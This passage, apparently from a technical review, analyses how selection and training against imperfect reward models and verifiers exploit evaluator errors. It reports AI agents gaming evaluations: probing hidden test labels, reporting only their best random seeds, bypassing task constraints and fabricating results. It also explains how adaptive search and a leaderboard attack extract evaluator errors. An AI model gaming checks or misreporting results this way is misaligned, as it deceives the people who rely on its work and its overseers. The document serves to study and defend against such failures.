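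In their experiments, more training comparisons gave better results, but α and β didn't follow a clean pattern as the data grew. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes a law in which the largest achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of training comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the user allows.

Their theory treats the qualities of all possible answers as independent normal draws with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a random share p of these answers relevant. They prove that no way of using the comparisons can produce a gain above

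σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The KL divergence K gives one upper bound on the gain, which is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t. Minimizing over t tightens this to σ√(2K). When σ = 1 and n = 1000, the bound is 3.44, while best-of-n with a perfect evaluator achieves 3.24.

The number of comparisons, M, sets the other limit on the gain. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which at most about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The comparisons carry no information about the rest, so choosing one of those gives an average answer. The gain therefore can't exceed the expected quality of the best of roughly 2pM draws, which grows as the square root of the logarithm of the number of draws. Going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises √log M by only 22%.

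Aouad and colleagues also describe a training set that compares every pair among about √(2M) answers, which reveals their full order. When K and log(p√(2M)) are both large, the gain is about σ√(2 min{K, log(p√(2M))}), which is within a factor of √2 of the upper limit.

To test the law, they treated the scores of a 70-billion-parameter reward model as true quality and trained reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on its preferences. They varied the training set from 600 to 300,000 comparisons by changing the number of prompts, with 300 comparisons per prompt. They ran best-of-n on 128 new prompts with up to 8,192 answers each and recorded each reward model's highest gain at any n.

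For the smallest reward model, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain. A straight line in M explained 57.1% and √M explained 80.3%, so returns to more data clearly diminish quickly. The evidence for the square root is weaker, because log M without it explained 99.0%. With larger reward models and noiseless labels, √log M predicted significantly better than log M. With realistic label noise, which changed a third of the labels, √log M explained 94.7–96.3%, less than the 97–99% in the paper's abstract. With this noise, log M fitted slightly better for the smallest model.

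### What the data law implies for n

Aouad and colleagues recommend setting K close to log(pM). A smaller K would give up some of the possible gain, and a larger one risks exploitation. For best-of-n, K is about log n − 1, so the rule makes n proportional to pM. Doubling the number of comparisons would therefore double the recommended number of candidates and raise K by 0.69 nats.

The rule can't supply a starting value for n, because it depends on p, a simplified stand-in for how well comparisons on some prompts carry over to others, and nobody knows p for a real reward model. If the guess for p is ten times too high, so is n. The gap between the theory's upper and lower bounds changes the gain by at most a factor of √2, but it leaves n much less certain. The lower bound contains √M where the upper one contains M, so the useful n could grow as slowly as √M or as fast as M.

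The experiments didn't test the recommendation either. They located each peak by measuring true quality, which shows how high the peak is but not whether someone could have found it from M alone. The theory also doesn't predict a decline. In its construction, each answer's score is its expected quality given the comparisons, so searching beyond log(pM) stops helping but does no harm. With real reward models, searching too far can lower true quality. The law is most useful to someone who has already found a good n with true evaluations and then retrains the evaluator on four times as much data. They could reasonably try two to four times as many candidates, then check again.

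### Whether best-of-n is a good method

Theorists disagree about whether best-of-n makes good use of an imperfect evaluator. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) attributes the case against it to Huang and colleagues (2025), who assume that the average squared difference between score and true quality is small on ordinary answers, and who measure success by average true quality. Under those assumptions, best-of-n can lose more quality than necessary even with the best n. Huang and colleagues propose a more complicated method that penalizes moving far from the language model's ordinary output, measured by the χ² divergence.

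Sriraman and Block change both the assumption and the measure of success. They assume a small pairwise error ε, which is the share of random pairs on which the evaluator and true quality disagree about the order, with a disagreement about a tie counting half. They measure success by win rate, which is the chance that the selected answer is truly better than an ordinary one, again counting ties as half. They compare best-of-n with an ideal policy π*, any better way of answering that someone might hope to match, and show that best-of-n's win rate falls short of the ideal policy's by at most a constant times

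n·ε·log(1/ε) + E_m, where m = n/log(1/ε)

The first term accounts for exploitation. Best-of-n can make an answer at most n times as likely as it was before, so it can magnify the effect of misordered pairs by at most a factor of n. The second term, E_m, accounts for searching too little. It is the total, over all answers, of the amount by which the ideal policy's probability exceeds m times the language model's. If the ideal policy often gives answers that the language model almost never writes, a small pool won't contain them.

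A good n balances the two terms. Sriraman and Block also prove that for any selection method there are cases where it loses as much as best-of-n with a well-chosen n, up to a logarithmic factor. In these cases, true quality is higher than the score on a small set of answers that can't be identified from the scores.

Both results can be right because win rate doesn't measure how bad an answer is. Suppose the faulty answers in the 98% example are harmful, with a quality of −100 instead of 0. They were already the worst answers, so the order doesn't change, pairwise accuracy stays at 98%, and the best-of-10 winner still has a win rate of 82%. But average true quality is −0.51 for one random answer and −8.7 for best-of-10, because a faulty answer wins about a tenth of the time. Changing the faulty answers' quality to −100 also raises the squared error from 0.01 to about 102 if u is the predicted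 quality, so this evaluator would no longer satisfy Huang and colleagues' assumption.

A small pairwise error therefore doesn't limit the loss in average quality, and Sriraman and Block prove this for every selection method. Suppose the evaluator gives one top score to 10% of answers and a lower score to the rest. Of the top-scoring answers, 99% have quality V and 1% have quality 0, as do all the lower-scoring answers. The pairwise error is only 0.1%. But the worthless 1% could be any part of the top group, including a part that the method picks at least as often as the others. The method then loses at least 0.01·V on average compared with always choosing a good answer, and V can be as large as we like. If quality can't exceed 10, the loss in this example could be as small as 0.1, so the argument matters most where a few answers can be extremely good or extremely harmful.

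When every answer is either right or wrong, win rate and average quality rank methods identically, and both papers find that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal. The dispute therefore hardly matters when selecting answers to maths problems or programs that either pass or fail their tests. For medical advice, average quality is the better measure because one dangerous answer can outweigh many slightly better ones.

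Sriraman and Block report that in Huang and colleagues' own experiments, best-of-n with a well-chosen n mostly did better than the complicated method or needed fewer samples. Neither paper supports using best-of-n with as many candidates as the budget allows.

### Choosing n from labelled answers

The most direct way to limit search pressure is to measure true quality at different numbers of candidates, n, and keep the n with the highest quality. One set of N labelled answers per prompt is enough to estimate quality at every n up to N. When the answers are sorted from lowest to highest score, the answer in position i has the highest score in C(i − 1, n − 1) of the C(N, n) possible pools of size n, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Averaging the true qualities with these weights gives the estimate for one prompt, and averaging over prompts gives the whole curve.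 Gao et al. and Aouad et al. both drew their curves with this kind of estimator.

HedgeTune, an algorithm from Khalaf and colleagues, solves for the peak instead. It takes a set of answers with both scores and true qualities, converts each score to its position u, and finds the n that satisfies

∫ r(u)(1 + n·ln u)uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0

The left side is the rate at which average true quality changes with n, so it is zero at a peak. For the 98% evaluator, the solution is n = 9.49, between the two best values. Khalaf and colleagues call this a one-time calibration because the user needs the true evaluations only to choose n.

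They distinguish four regimes according to whether true quality rises or falls with the score at the two ends of the ranking:

| Regime | Among the lowest scores | Among the highest scores | Effect of more search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonic improvement | Rises | Rises | Always helps |
| Reward hacking | Rises | Falls | Helps, then harms |
| Reward grokking | Falls | Rises | Harms, then helps |
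| Immediate decline | Falls | Falls | Always harms |

It's safer to look at the whole curve r(u) than only at its ends. Quality is flat at 0 within the top 1% of the 98% evaluator's ranking, and the formal version of the rule treats a flat curve as rising, so it would label a clear case of reward hacking as monotonic improvement.

HedgeTune also relies on a theorem that true quality has at most one peak or trough as n grows. The theorem holds if r(u) changes direction at most once, but not in general. Suppose answers have quality 1 when u is between 0.4 and 0.6 or between 0.99 and 0.995, and quality 0 otherwise. The winner's average quality peaks at 0.21 at n = 2, falls to 0.05 at n = 9, and rises to a higher peak of 0.25 at n = 138, which an algorithm that stops at the first peak would miss.

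Labels near the top of the ranking matter most, but a random sample of 200 answers has a 13% chance of including none from the top 1%. The 98% evaluator would then have a perfect record on the sample, and HedgeTune would recommend as many candidates as possible. Labelling extra high-scoring answers solves this, as long as the calculation gives each answer the weight it would have in a random sample.

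### Selecting less greedily

Other methods let the user draw a large pool but don't always return the highest-scoring answer. In soft best-of-n, the chance of returning an answer with score s is proportional to e^(λs). At λ = 0 every answer is equally likely, and as λ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. For a fixed n, HedgeTune looks for the λ at which higher scores no longer correlate with higher true quality among the returned answers.

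Khalaf and colleagues tested this on 60,000 answers to one prompt. They made the scores equal to true quality except among the top-scoring answers, where true quality fell as the score rose. Even when this affected only the top 5% of answers, the best λ gave about 10% more true quality than ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50. In a more realistic test, they trained small reward models on the preferences of a larger one and scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. A good λ again kept the peak quality without the later decline as n grew. When a reward model gave higher scores to worse answers throughout, the best λ was 0, which means ignoring the scores.

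Soft best-of-n depends on the gaps between scores, so doubling all the scores on a prompt changes its choices, while adding a constant to them does not. Using raw scores also makes it vulnerable to heavy-tailed errors. With λ = 1, if an error raises one of 1,000 equally scored answers by 10 points, that answer is chosen 96% of the time. Khalaf and colleagues remove this problem in their analysis by first converting scores to positions in the ranking.

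They also propose best-of-Poisson, which has only one parameter to set. It draws a number from a Poisson distribution, adds one, generates that many candidates, and keeps the highest-scoring one. When scores are uniformly distributed, its KL divergence is at most 0.007 nats above the minimum possible for the same average score.

Coverage regularization, from Sriraman and Block, draws N answers and returns one at random from the top N/M by score. No answer becomes much more than M times as likely as it was before selection, however large N is. In the bound on lost win rate, M replaces n in the exploitation term, so the user can draw more candidates without making exploitation worse. A larger N only reduces a separate term, 1/N.

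On the 98% evaluator, drawing 70 answers and returning one of the top ten at random gives an average quality of 0.85, compared with 0.81 for the best ordinary best-of-n. A random choice from the top seventh rarely returns a faulty answer and never a low-scoring one, whereas a pool of ten occasionally contains only mediocre answers. The choice of M still matters, because with M = 100 and a very large pool, nearly every returned answer would be faulty. If the faulty answers had a quality of −100, no value of M would do better than a random answer.

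### Penalizing unusual answers

The methods above treat all answers with the same score alike. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (ICLR 2026), Yu, Wu and Block instead lower the scores of answers that look unfamiliar to the reward model. This is a form of pessimism, which means preferring a cautious estimate when evidence is limited.

One method trains a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal representations of the language model's ordinary answers. The network's error is small on familiar kinds of answer and larger on unusual ones. The method subtracts a multiple of this error from each answer's reward score and picks the answer with the highest result. Training the network requires prompts and sampled answers but no quality labels.

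They tested it with a 3-billion-parameter language model, pools of up to 512 answers, and a small network trained only on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. MATH-500 contains harder maths, and BIG-Bench Hard contains varied reasoning tasks. The table gives accuracy at the best n and at n = 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 79.3 → 71.5 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 17.3 → 1.7 |
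| Reward model with penalty | 82.6 → 81.1 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 18.5 → 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 → 80.3 | 13.6 → 11.9 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

The penalty prevented most, but not all, of the decline on GSM8K, contrary to the paper's statement that accuracy there kept improving with n. On the other two sets, which were outside its training problems, the penalty slowed the decline but didn't stop it. On both, choosing the most familiar-looking answer worked better than combining familiarity with the reward model's score. The reward model was evidently a poor guide there, so these results may be weak evidence of how much the penalty would help a good one.

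The penalty can only catch errors on answers that look unusual. If the faulty 1% in the 98% example looked ordinary to the reward model, subtracting the penalty wouldn't push them down.

The penalty also needs the right weight. Yu, Wu and Block vary the weight from 0, which uses only the reward model, to 1, which uses only the penalty. On GSM8K, accuracy at n = 512 was 71.2% at a weight of 0, 72.5% at 0.2, 80.2% at 0.6 and 81.0% at 0.8. A weight of 0.2 gained only 1.3 percentage points, and finding out that 0.8 is better requires knowing which answers are correct.

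### Which methods need true evaluations

Choosing a good setting requires true evaluations for every method here, including the one that needs none for training. The last column gives the best average quality each method can reach on the 98% evaluator. These values are calculated using positions in the ranking as scores and, for soft best-of-n and coverage regularization, a very large pool.

| Method | What the user must choose | Where true evaluations come in | Best quality on the 98% evaluator |
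|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n, with or without HedgeTune | n | Finding the peak | 0.81 |
| Soft best-of-n | λ, for a given n | Finding the best λ | 0.81 |
| Coverage regularization | M | Finding the best M | 0.86 |
| Pessimism | Strength of the penalty | Choosing the strength, not training the penalty | Depends on whether faulty answers look unusual |

Khalaf and colleagues suggest using an LLM judge or a larger reward model as a cheaper way to estimate true quality for this calibration. This works only to the extent that the substitute scores the evaluator's top-ranked answers correctly. If it overrates the same answers as the evaluator, the calibration will show no peak in quality, and searching further will look worthwhile. A modest number of labels from experts or experiments, concentrated on high-scoring answers, is a better basis for the choice.

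## How adaptive search finds the evaluator's errors

In best-of-n, the candidates are independent, so one candidate's score doesn't affect the next candidate. An adaptive search uses earlier scores to choose what to try next. It might continue the most promising half-written answers, revise the best program so far, or train the language model to write more answers like its high-scoring ones. This usually finds good candidates much faster, but it also finds the evaluator's mistakes much faster, because most of them recur from one answer to the next. A reward model that overrates bullet points in one answer will overrate them in the next, so the search can keep that gain in score and add others to it.

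### A hundred small errors

Suppose each candidate has 100 features that don't affect its quality, such as whether an answer opens with a greeting. Each feature has two settings, and the evaluator adds 0.1 to the score for one and subtracts 0.1 for the other. In a random candidate, these errors mostly cancel. Their sum has mean 0 and standard deviation √(100 × 0.1²) = 1, and the largest sum among 100 random candidates is about 2.5. If true quality has a standard deviation of 3, this evaluator ranks 90% of random pairs correctly.

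An adaptive search can start from one random candidate, flip the features one at a time, and keep each flip that raises the score. After 101 scores, one for the starting candidate and one for each feature, every feature is at its favourable setting and the error is 10. Best-of-n would need about 2¹⁰⁰ draws, or roughly 10³⁰, to find a candidate with the same error.

The damage is worse if each favourable setting also lowers quality, say by 0.05. A typical starting candidate already has 50 of these settings, and the search flips the other 50. Each flip adds 0.2 to the error and takes 0.05 from quality, so the score rises by 0.15. In total, the search raises the score by 7.5 and lowers quality by 2.5. If candidates differ only in these features, best-of-100 raises the score by 1.9 and lowers quality by 0.6.

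The searcher doesn't need to know what the features are. Flipping one at random each time and keeping the flips that raise the score produces an error of about 6.3 after 100 scores and 10 after about 450. This works because a flip changes the error by the same amount in every candidate. If each candidate's error were independent, finding one with a large error wouldn't help the searcher find others. The largest error in 100 tries would then be about 2.5, however the searcher chose the candidates.

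### How much a search can learn about the errors

Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, studied analysts who run many analyses on one dataset and report the most striking result. Their main theorem also applies to someone who picks a candidate by its score. It treats the evaluator's errors as random, as if we could retrain the evaluator many times on fresh data. If each candidate's error has mean zero and is sub-Gaussian with scale σ, the winner's average over-prediction is at most

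σ√(2I)

where I is the mutual information between the choice of winner and the scores. It measures, in nats, how strongly the choice depends on the evaluator's errors, and it is zero if the errors have no influence on the choice.

To prove the bound, let Δ be a candidate's average error in the cases where it wins. Shifting the mean of a sub-Gaussian error by Δ requires a KL divergence of at least Δ²/(2σ²). Averaging over the possible winners shows that I is at least the average of Δ²/(2σ²). The average of Δ² is at least the square of the average of Δ, so rearranging gives the bound.

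In best-of-n, I is at most log n, so the bound is σ√(2 log n), close to the one derived earlier. For n = 100 and σ = 1, the bound is 3.0. Choosing at random among the top m₀ candidates reduces it to σ√(2 log(n/m₀)), which is another reason to use the coverage regularization described in the previous section.

Adaptive search can use far more information. Russo and Zou prove that I is at most the sum of what each successive score reveals about the errors. In the example, each flip reveals which setting the evaluator scores higher, which is one bit, or 0.69 nats. A hundred flips reveal 69 nats, which raises the bound to 11.8, compared with an actual error of 10. The error can therefore grow as the square root of the number of scores k, while in best-of-n it grows only as √(log k). With 10,000 features that each contribute ±0.01 to the error, the standard deviation is still 1. The largest error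 among 10,000 random candidates is about 3.9, while flipping the features one at a time produces an error of 100.

The theorem gives only an upper limit. When one candidate is clearly the best, the choice depends little on the evaluator's errors, so the optimizer's curse shrinks as the options move further apart in value.

A single adaptive step can be enough to exploit an evaluator's errors. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on machine-learning competitions in which a public leaderboard scores each entry on n hidden yes-or-no labels. The attacker submits k random guesses at the full set of labels, keeps those that score better than chance, and submits their majority vote. The vote's leaderboard accuracy exceeds 50% by an amount of order √(k/n), although its accuracy on new labels is still 50%. The same method works on the 100 features. If we take the above-average half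 of 100 random candidates and give each feature its most common setting among them, the resulting candidate has an error of over 4, compared with about 2.5 for the best of the original 100.

Adding noise to the scores slows the search's discovery of the evaluator's errors. In a model with normally distributed errors, Russo and Zou show that noise which increases gradually with each query reduces the growth in error over k queries from √k to k^(1/4). But the noise also hides small improvements in quality. Blum and Hardt instead propose releasing a new score only when it beats the previous best by a clear margin. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) shows that this fails against an attacker with unlimited submissions who builds a model step by step. In one test, the attacker selected ten features, all of which matched shuffled labels by chance.

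People who aren't trying to cheat may do much less harm. Blum and Hardt examined 1,785 submissions from 200 teams in a real photo-rating competition and found little overfitting. The top 50 submissions scored slightly worse on the public labels than on the private ones. They suggest that competitors in effect apply the margin rule themselves when they only check whether an entry is well above their previous best. An automated search that accepts every tiny gain doesn't apply this rule, so it lacks that protection.

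Adaptive searches differ in where they store what they have learned about the evaluator:

| Form of search | What earlier scores decide | What carries an error forward |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step guided search | Which unfinished answers to continue | The beginning of the answer |
| Evolutionary search or repeated revision | Which candidates to modify or combine | The surviving candidates |
| Reinforcement learning | Which kinds of answer become more likely | The language model's weights |

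### Guided search on reasoning problems

Beam search is a common form of step-by-step search. A language model writes several possible next steps for a solution, a verifier scores each unfinished solution, and the search continues from only the top few.

Yu, Li and Wang (2025) tested this in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, using two 7-billion-parameter models and two kinds of verifier. A process reward model estimates whether the steps so far are correct, and an outcome value model estimates the chance that an unfinished solution will reach the right answer. For each number of finished solutions, the paper compared the search with the same number of independent samples and counted a problem as solved if at least one solution was right.

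On GSM8K's grade-school problems, search with the process reward model was over 20% ahead when each method produced one solution. By the time each had produced 16, search had fallen behind, and at 32 it was about 5% behind. On MATH, a set of competition problems, it ended nearly 30% behind. Search with the outcome value model ended about 10% behind on GSM8K and 20% behind on MATH. The search fell behind even though it generated far more text, with eight versions of each step for every solution it kept.

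The losses were larger on harder and less familiar problems. With DeepSeekMath 7B and the outcome value model, search at 32 solutions was 3.1% behind on the easiest MATH problems and 23.9% behind on the hardest. When training left out the hardest problems, the gap on them grew to 32.8%.

These figures measure whether any of the solutions is right, not whether the user could identify it. Solutions that share a beginning also vary less than independent samples, so part of the gap may come from lost variety. But the verifiers clearly contributed. To see why the searches with the outcome value model failed, Yu and colleagues completed each unfinished solution several times and counted it as valid if any completion reached the right answer. They traced 77–89% of failures to a step where valid solutions existed but the verifier ranked all of them too low to keep. These mistakes compound, so if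 each selection keeps a valid solution 95% of the time, one survives ten selections only about 60% of the time. Best-of-n avoids this compounding because it scores only finished answers.

Guided search can fail even when the evaluator's scores are exact. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) constructs a case where the score for an unfinished answer is the exact average of the rewards of its possible continuations, yet beam search discards the start of the best answer. For answers of H tokens, this happens at every beam width up to 2^(H/2 − 1). Because the score is an average, a beginning with many fairly good continuations can score higher than one that leads to a single excellent answer.

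Results with newer models are mixed. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (2025) used Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and its own process reward model in a small test of 23 problems. Tree search, which can return to earlier branches, did not beat best-of-n despite using more compute, and the reward model became less reliable as solutions got longer. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that wider beams sharply lowered the accuracy of the reasoning models R1 and QwQ-32B and did not help GPT-OSS-120B or Qwen3-32B. This is weaker evidence about learned evaluators, because beam search can also rank unfinished answers by the language model's own probabilities.

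In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), a search used an LLM judge with a grading rubric to score unfinished responses from 0 to 100. Results improved in every setting as the search grew from 4 continuations per step to 20. The search beat writing one response directly in most comparisons, but it did worse with Llama-3.1-8B on science questions, especially at small budgets. Asking the model to revise its response with the judge's guidance helped in all settings. The search budgets were modest, so results could still get worse in larger searches.

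An evaluator may be able to rule out clearly poor unfinished answers even if it can't identify the best one. *Aligning Tree-Search Policies with Fixed Token Budgets in Test-Time Scaling of LLMs* (2026) reports gains from tree search with an imperfect 7-billion-parameter process reward model, and attributes them mainly to removing clearly poor paths. The best search method also depends on the problem. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective* (2024) found that choosing it by question difficulty could nearly beat best-of-n with as little as a quarter of the computation.

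The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) recommends tree search only with a reward model that is at least 90% accurate. I wouldn't rely on that threshold, because the evaluator with 100 small errors ranks 90% of random pairs correctly, yet a simple search pushes its error to ten standard deviations.

### Evolutionary search and automated research

An evolutionary search keeps a population of candidates, modifies or combines the high-scoring ones, and adds the results to the population. Several automated research systems work this way, with language models writing the modifications.

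Akhbari (2026), in *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems*, compares ten systems and calls the loss from selecting by an inaccurate score the "overfitting tax". He argues that in an evolutionary search this tax depends on the total number of candidates scored, so spreading the same number of candidates over more generations doesn't necessarily reduce it. In the 100-feature example, a hundred adaptive scores produced an error that would take 10³⁰ independent draws to find. This suggests that the total can even understate the problem, because later generations inherit earlier errors.

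The paper is conceptual and doesn't measure how the gap between score and quality grows over generations. Most of the ten systems use a program or simulator as their evaluator rather than a learned model. The evidence for exploitation by research agents therefore comes mostly from audits of scoring code and experimental results. Akhbari cites MLR-Bench, where 8 of 10 audited tasks had fabricated or invalid results. Akhbari also cites a catalogue by the evaluation organization METR of 103 cases in which frontier models bypassed or ignored a task's constraints without being prompted to.

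The most detailed examples come from the Automated Alignment Researcher, in which nine parallel copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better ways to train a strong model on a weaker model's labels. Akhbari describes agents that submitted both possible labels for a hidden test example and compared the scores to find the right one. This is the same procedure as flipping one feature at a time. With N hidden yes-or-no labels and exact scores, N + 1 submissions are enough to get a perfect result. Other agents ran a method with many random seeds and shared only the best run, which is best-of-n selection on noise.

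AIRA₂, an evolutionary system for machine-learning tasks, divides its data into three parts. Agents train on one part, the search selects candidates by their scores on another, and the last stays hidden until the run ends. The hidden part exposes candidates that fit quirks of the data used for selection, but not mistakes in the scoring rule, because the same rule scores the hidden part. The Automated Alignment Researcher's agents found shortcuts that exploit such mistakes, such as always giving the most frequent answer in maths, and these also scored well on hidden data.

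A search that keeps making true evaluations has less opportunity to accumulate errors. In the GPU-kernel study described earlier, the surrogate only chose which programs to time, and the measured speeds decided which ones the search built on. A program the surrogate overrated could waste a measurement, but it couldn't become the parent of many others unless it was actually fast.

### When training increases accepted errors

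Reinforcement learning changes the language model's weights, so an exploit found on one prompt can spread to others. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyses this for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a verifier accepts or rejects each answer. The analysis uses gradient flow, which treats training as a smooth, noise-free climb in average reward. It assumes a fixed verifier that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones.

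Let p be the share of the model's answers that the verifier accepts, and q the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The share of all answers that are correct is p(1 − q), which changes at the rate

(1 − q)·(dp/dt) − p·(dq/dt)

Training never lowers p in this model, but correctness falls whenever the second term exceeds the first. For example, if acceptance rises from 60% to 70% while the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises from 20% to 35%, correctness falls from 48% to 45.5%.

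Moya and colleagues also show when q grows. Let s_G, s_H and s_N be the directions in the model's parameters that most increase the log-probability of correct answers, accepted errors and rejected answers. The wrong share grows exactly when

(s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N) + q|s_H − s_G|² > 0

The first term is positive when changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour accepted errors over correct answers. The second term is never negative, and it grows with q because accepted errors contribute more to the reward signal as they become more common.

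If a model has only three possible answers, one of each kind, and training can adjust each one's weight separately, the condition becomes −1 + 2q > 0. Accepted errors then become more common only if they already make up more than half of the accepted answers, so errors that start out rare become rarer.

Now suppose training can adjust only how strongly the model favours citations. The rejected answer has no citations, the correct one has one, and a wrong answer that the verifier accepts has two. The condition becomes 1 + q > 0, which is always true. If the model starts with 90% rejected answers, 9.9% correct ones and 0.1% accepted errors, the verifier initially classifies 99.9% of its answers correctly. As training increases the preference for citations, the share of correct answers rises to 62%, then falls to 28% by the time the verifier accepts 99% of answers.

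In such a case, no method can detect the errors from the training record alone, which contains prompts, answers, the verifier's decisions and quantities computed from them. Moya and colleagues prove that this record would look the same whether or not some accepted answers were wrong. For the same reason, no correction based only on the record can guarantee fewer accepted errors without reducing correct answers. The proof assumes that the method has no outside knowledge of what a correct answer looks like, so a person who reads the answers can still notice that something is wrong.

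Audits provide the missing information, the true labels of some accepted answers. Moya and colleagues use these labels to adjust the direction of training. In their language-model experiment, reward rose while correctness fell, and the adjustment reversed that fall.

### Which errors do damage in training

Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors in this kind of training in *Checking the Checkers* and concluded that the type of error matters more than its frequency. An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is correct, and systematic if it depends on some other property, such as a keyword. A language model can learn to trigger systematic errors but not random ones.

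Suppose a verifier randomly accepts a share a of wrong answers and rejects a share b of correct ones. Correct answers then receive J = 1 − a − b more reward on average than wrong ones. J is also the denominator of the Rogan-Gladen formula, and training methods that compare each answer with its group's average depend on it. With 10% false acceptances and 20% false rejections, J is 0.7, so the training signal is weaker than with a perfect verifier but still favours correct answers. If J is 0, the rewards don't help training distinguish correct answers from wrong ones, and if J is negative, training favours wrong answers.

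The table shows results that Gupta and Joshi collected from separate studies.

| Verifier's error | Result of training |
|---|---|
| Flips the reward on 40% of questions | 72.0% accuracy on MATH-500, against 75.9% without errors |
| Accepts some wrong programs because the tests are incomplete | Training reward rose, but accuracy on new problems hardly changed |
| Wrongly accepts answers that open with "Certainly" | Accuracy stalled at 64.3% |
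| Wrongly accepts answers that contain "python" | 0.6% accuracy, against 85.6% without the error |

The last two rows come from one set of controlled arithmetic tasks. In those tasks, the damage depended on how often the model initially used the trigger and how much extra reward the trigger earned. The model didn't exploit a trigger that worked only half the time.

Similar failures occur with real evaluators. One LLM judge accepted typical openings of a reasoned answer, and 94% of the outputs of a model trained against it became just the words "Thought Process:". In another study, 5 of 10 training runs on maths collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted. When a model was trained against a process reward model, rephrasing its answers removed 43% of the gain in reward.

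An evaluator's accuracy on a fixed test set is only a rough guide to how training with it will turn out. In one study, judges with at most 81% accuracy made the language model worse than before training, while those with at least 92% improved it. But another verifier that was far more accurate than a rule-based checker improved training results by only 0.8 points. A checklist judge also produced better models than specialized reward models that scored higher on a benchmark. A process reward model that had withstood gradient-based attacks was still exploited in training.

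Adaptive search finds the evaluator's errors partly because the answers change. In one study, the share of wrong answers that a verifier rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the generator got stronger. The verifier had no reference answers, and the comparison took place outside training. Gupta and Joshi hypothesize that the same decline occurs in verifiers that compare answers with a reference.

An imperfect evaluator can still train a good model. In the 40% flipping experiment, Qwen2.5-7B started at 4.8% accuracy, so training achieved most of the possible gain. But tolerance for random errors varies, and they don't always just delay learning. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of questions had flipped rewards, although J was still 0.4. In a different setup with a limited training budget and a KL penalty, random flips lowered performance by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model.

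The evidence also comes from a narrow range of models. Of the 46 studies that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and most of the tasks were mathematical. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards, while Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. One proposed explanation is that the Qwen model had already seen many of the test problems. A good result with that model on that benchmark is therefore weak evidence that the verifier was accurate enough.

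## Warning signs before and during a search

True evaluations of the winners are the most reliable way to detect exploitation, but they are slow and expensive, and a search can go badly wrong before the results arrive. Cheaper checks can give an earlier warning by using test candidates of known quality, a second evaluator, or properties of the candidates that a program can measure. None of these checks measures the winners' true quality, so each can miss exploitation or give a false alarm.

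### Probing the evaluator before the run

A user can test an evaluator before any search by writing candidates of known quality. For each of perhaps 50 prompts, the user writes a good, a mediocre and a bad answer, then adds versions of the weaker answers with features that might inflate the score, such as padding or a confident tone. The user scores them all with the evaluator and records two numbers. The selection error is one minus the pairwise accuracy, counting ties as half correct. The signed error is the average of score minus true quality, so it is positive when the evaluator scores candidates too high on average.

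The signed error only makes sense if scores and quality are on the same scale. With a Bradley-Terry reward model, the user can instead subtract the good answer's score from the flawed answer's score on the same prompt, which cancels the arbitrary constant in the scores. If the difference is positive, a search can raise the score by adding the flaw.

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, tested whether such probes predict the results of training. They used rules that allow or block an AI agent's actions based on ten features of the situation, and a language model explained each decision by citing the features responsible. A program can compute the right features exactly, so the true quality of every explanation is known. This quality score is mainly F1, which combines precision (the share of cited features that are relevant) with recall (the share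 of relevant features that are cited).

They then built several worse verifiers, probed them on 60 situations, and trained a 4-billion-parameter model against each for 150 steps. One verifier checked only whether the cited features were sufficient to determine the decision. An explanation can pass this test by citing nearly every feature. If it cites eight features, including the only three that matter, its precision is 3/8 and its recall is 1, so its F1 score is 0.55. This verifier's selection error on the probes was 0.208. In training, the score it reported reached 0.940 while true quality fell from 0.731 to 0.667.

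The table compares it with other verifiers. Two values mean two training runs.

| What the verifier rewards | Selection error on probes | True quality after training | Verifier's final scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact true quality | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 | Correct |
| Sufficient features | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 | Too high |
| Recall without precision | 0.132 | 0.692 | Too high |
| Only the right decision | 0.504 | 0.714 | Too high |
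| True quality, with 15% of feature readings flipped | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 | Too low |
| True quality, with 5% of feature readings flipped | 0.043 | 0.821 | Slightly too low |

Selection error alone doesn't determine how these outcomes rank. The verifier that rewarded only the right decision ranked explanations no better than a coin flip, but it did less damage than some others because it gave almost every explanation full marks, which left the model with nothing to learn from in 137 of the 150 steps. The verifier with 15% flipped readings did about as much harm as the one that checked sufficiency, but its scores were low, so nobody would have mistaken the run for a success.

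Arunkumar and colleagues estimate that verifiers that score too high do 2.3 times as much damage per unit of selection error, after adjusting for steps without a learning signal. When they repeated the experiment with different software and models, the sufficiency verifier again lowered quality relative to the exact one in all ten runs, but by 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 originally. The probes therefore indicate the kind of failure more reliably than its severity.

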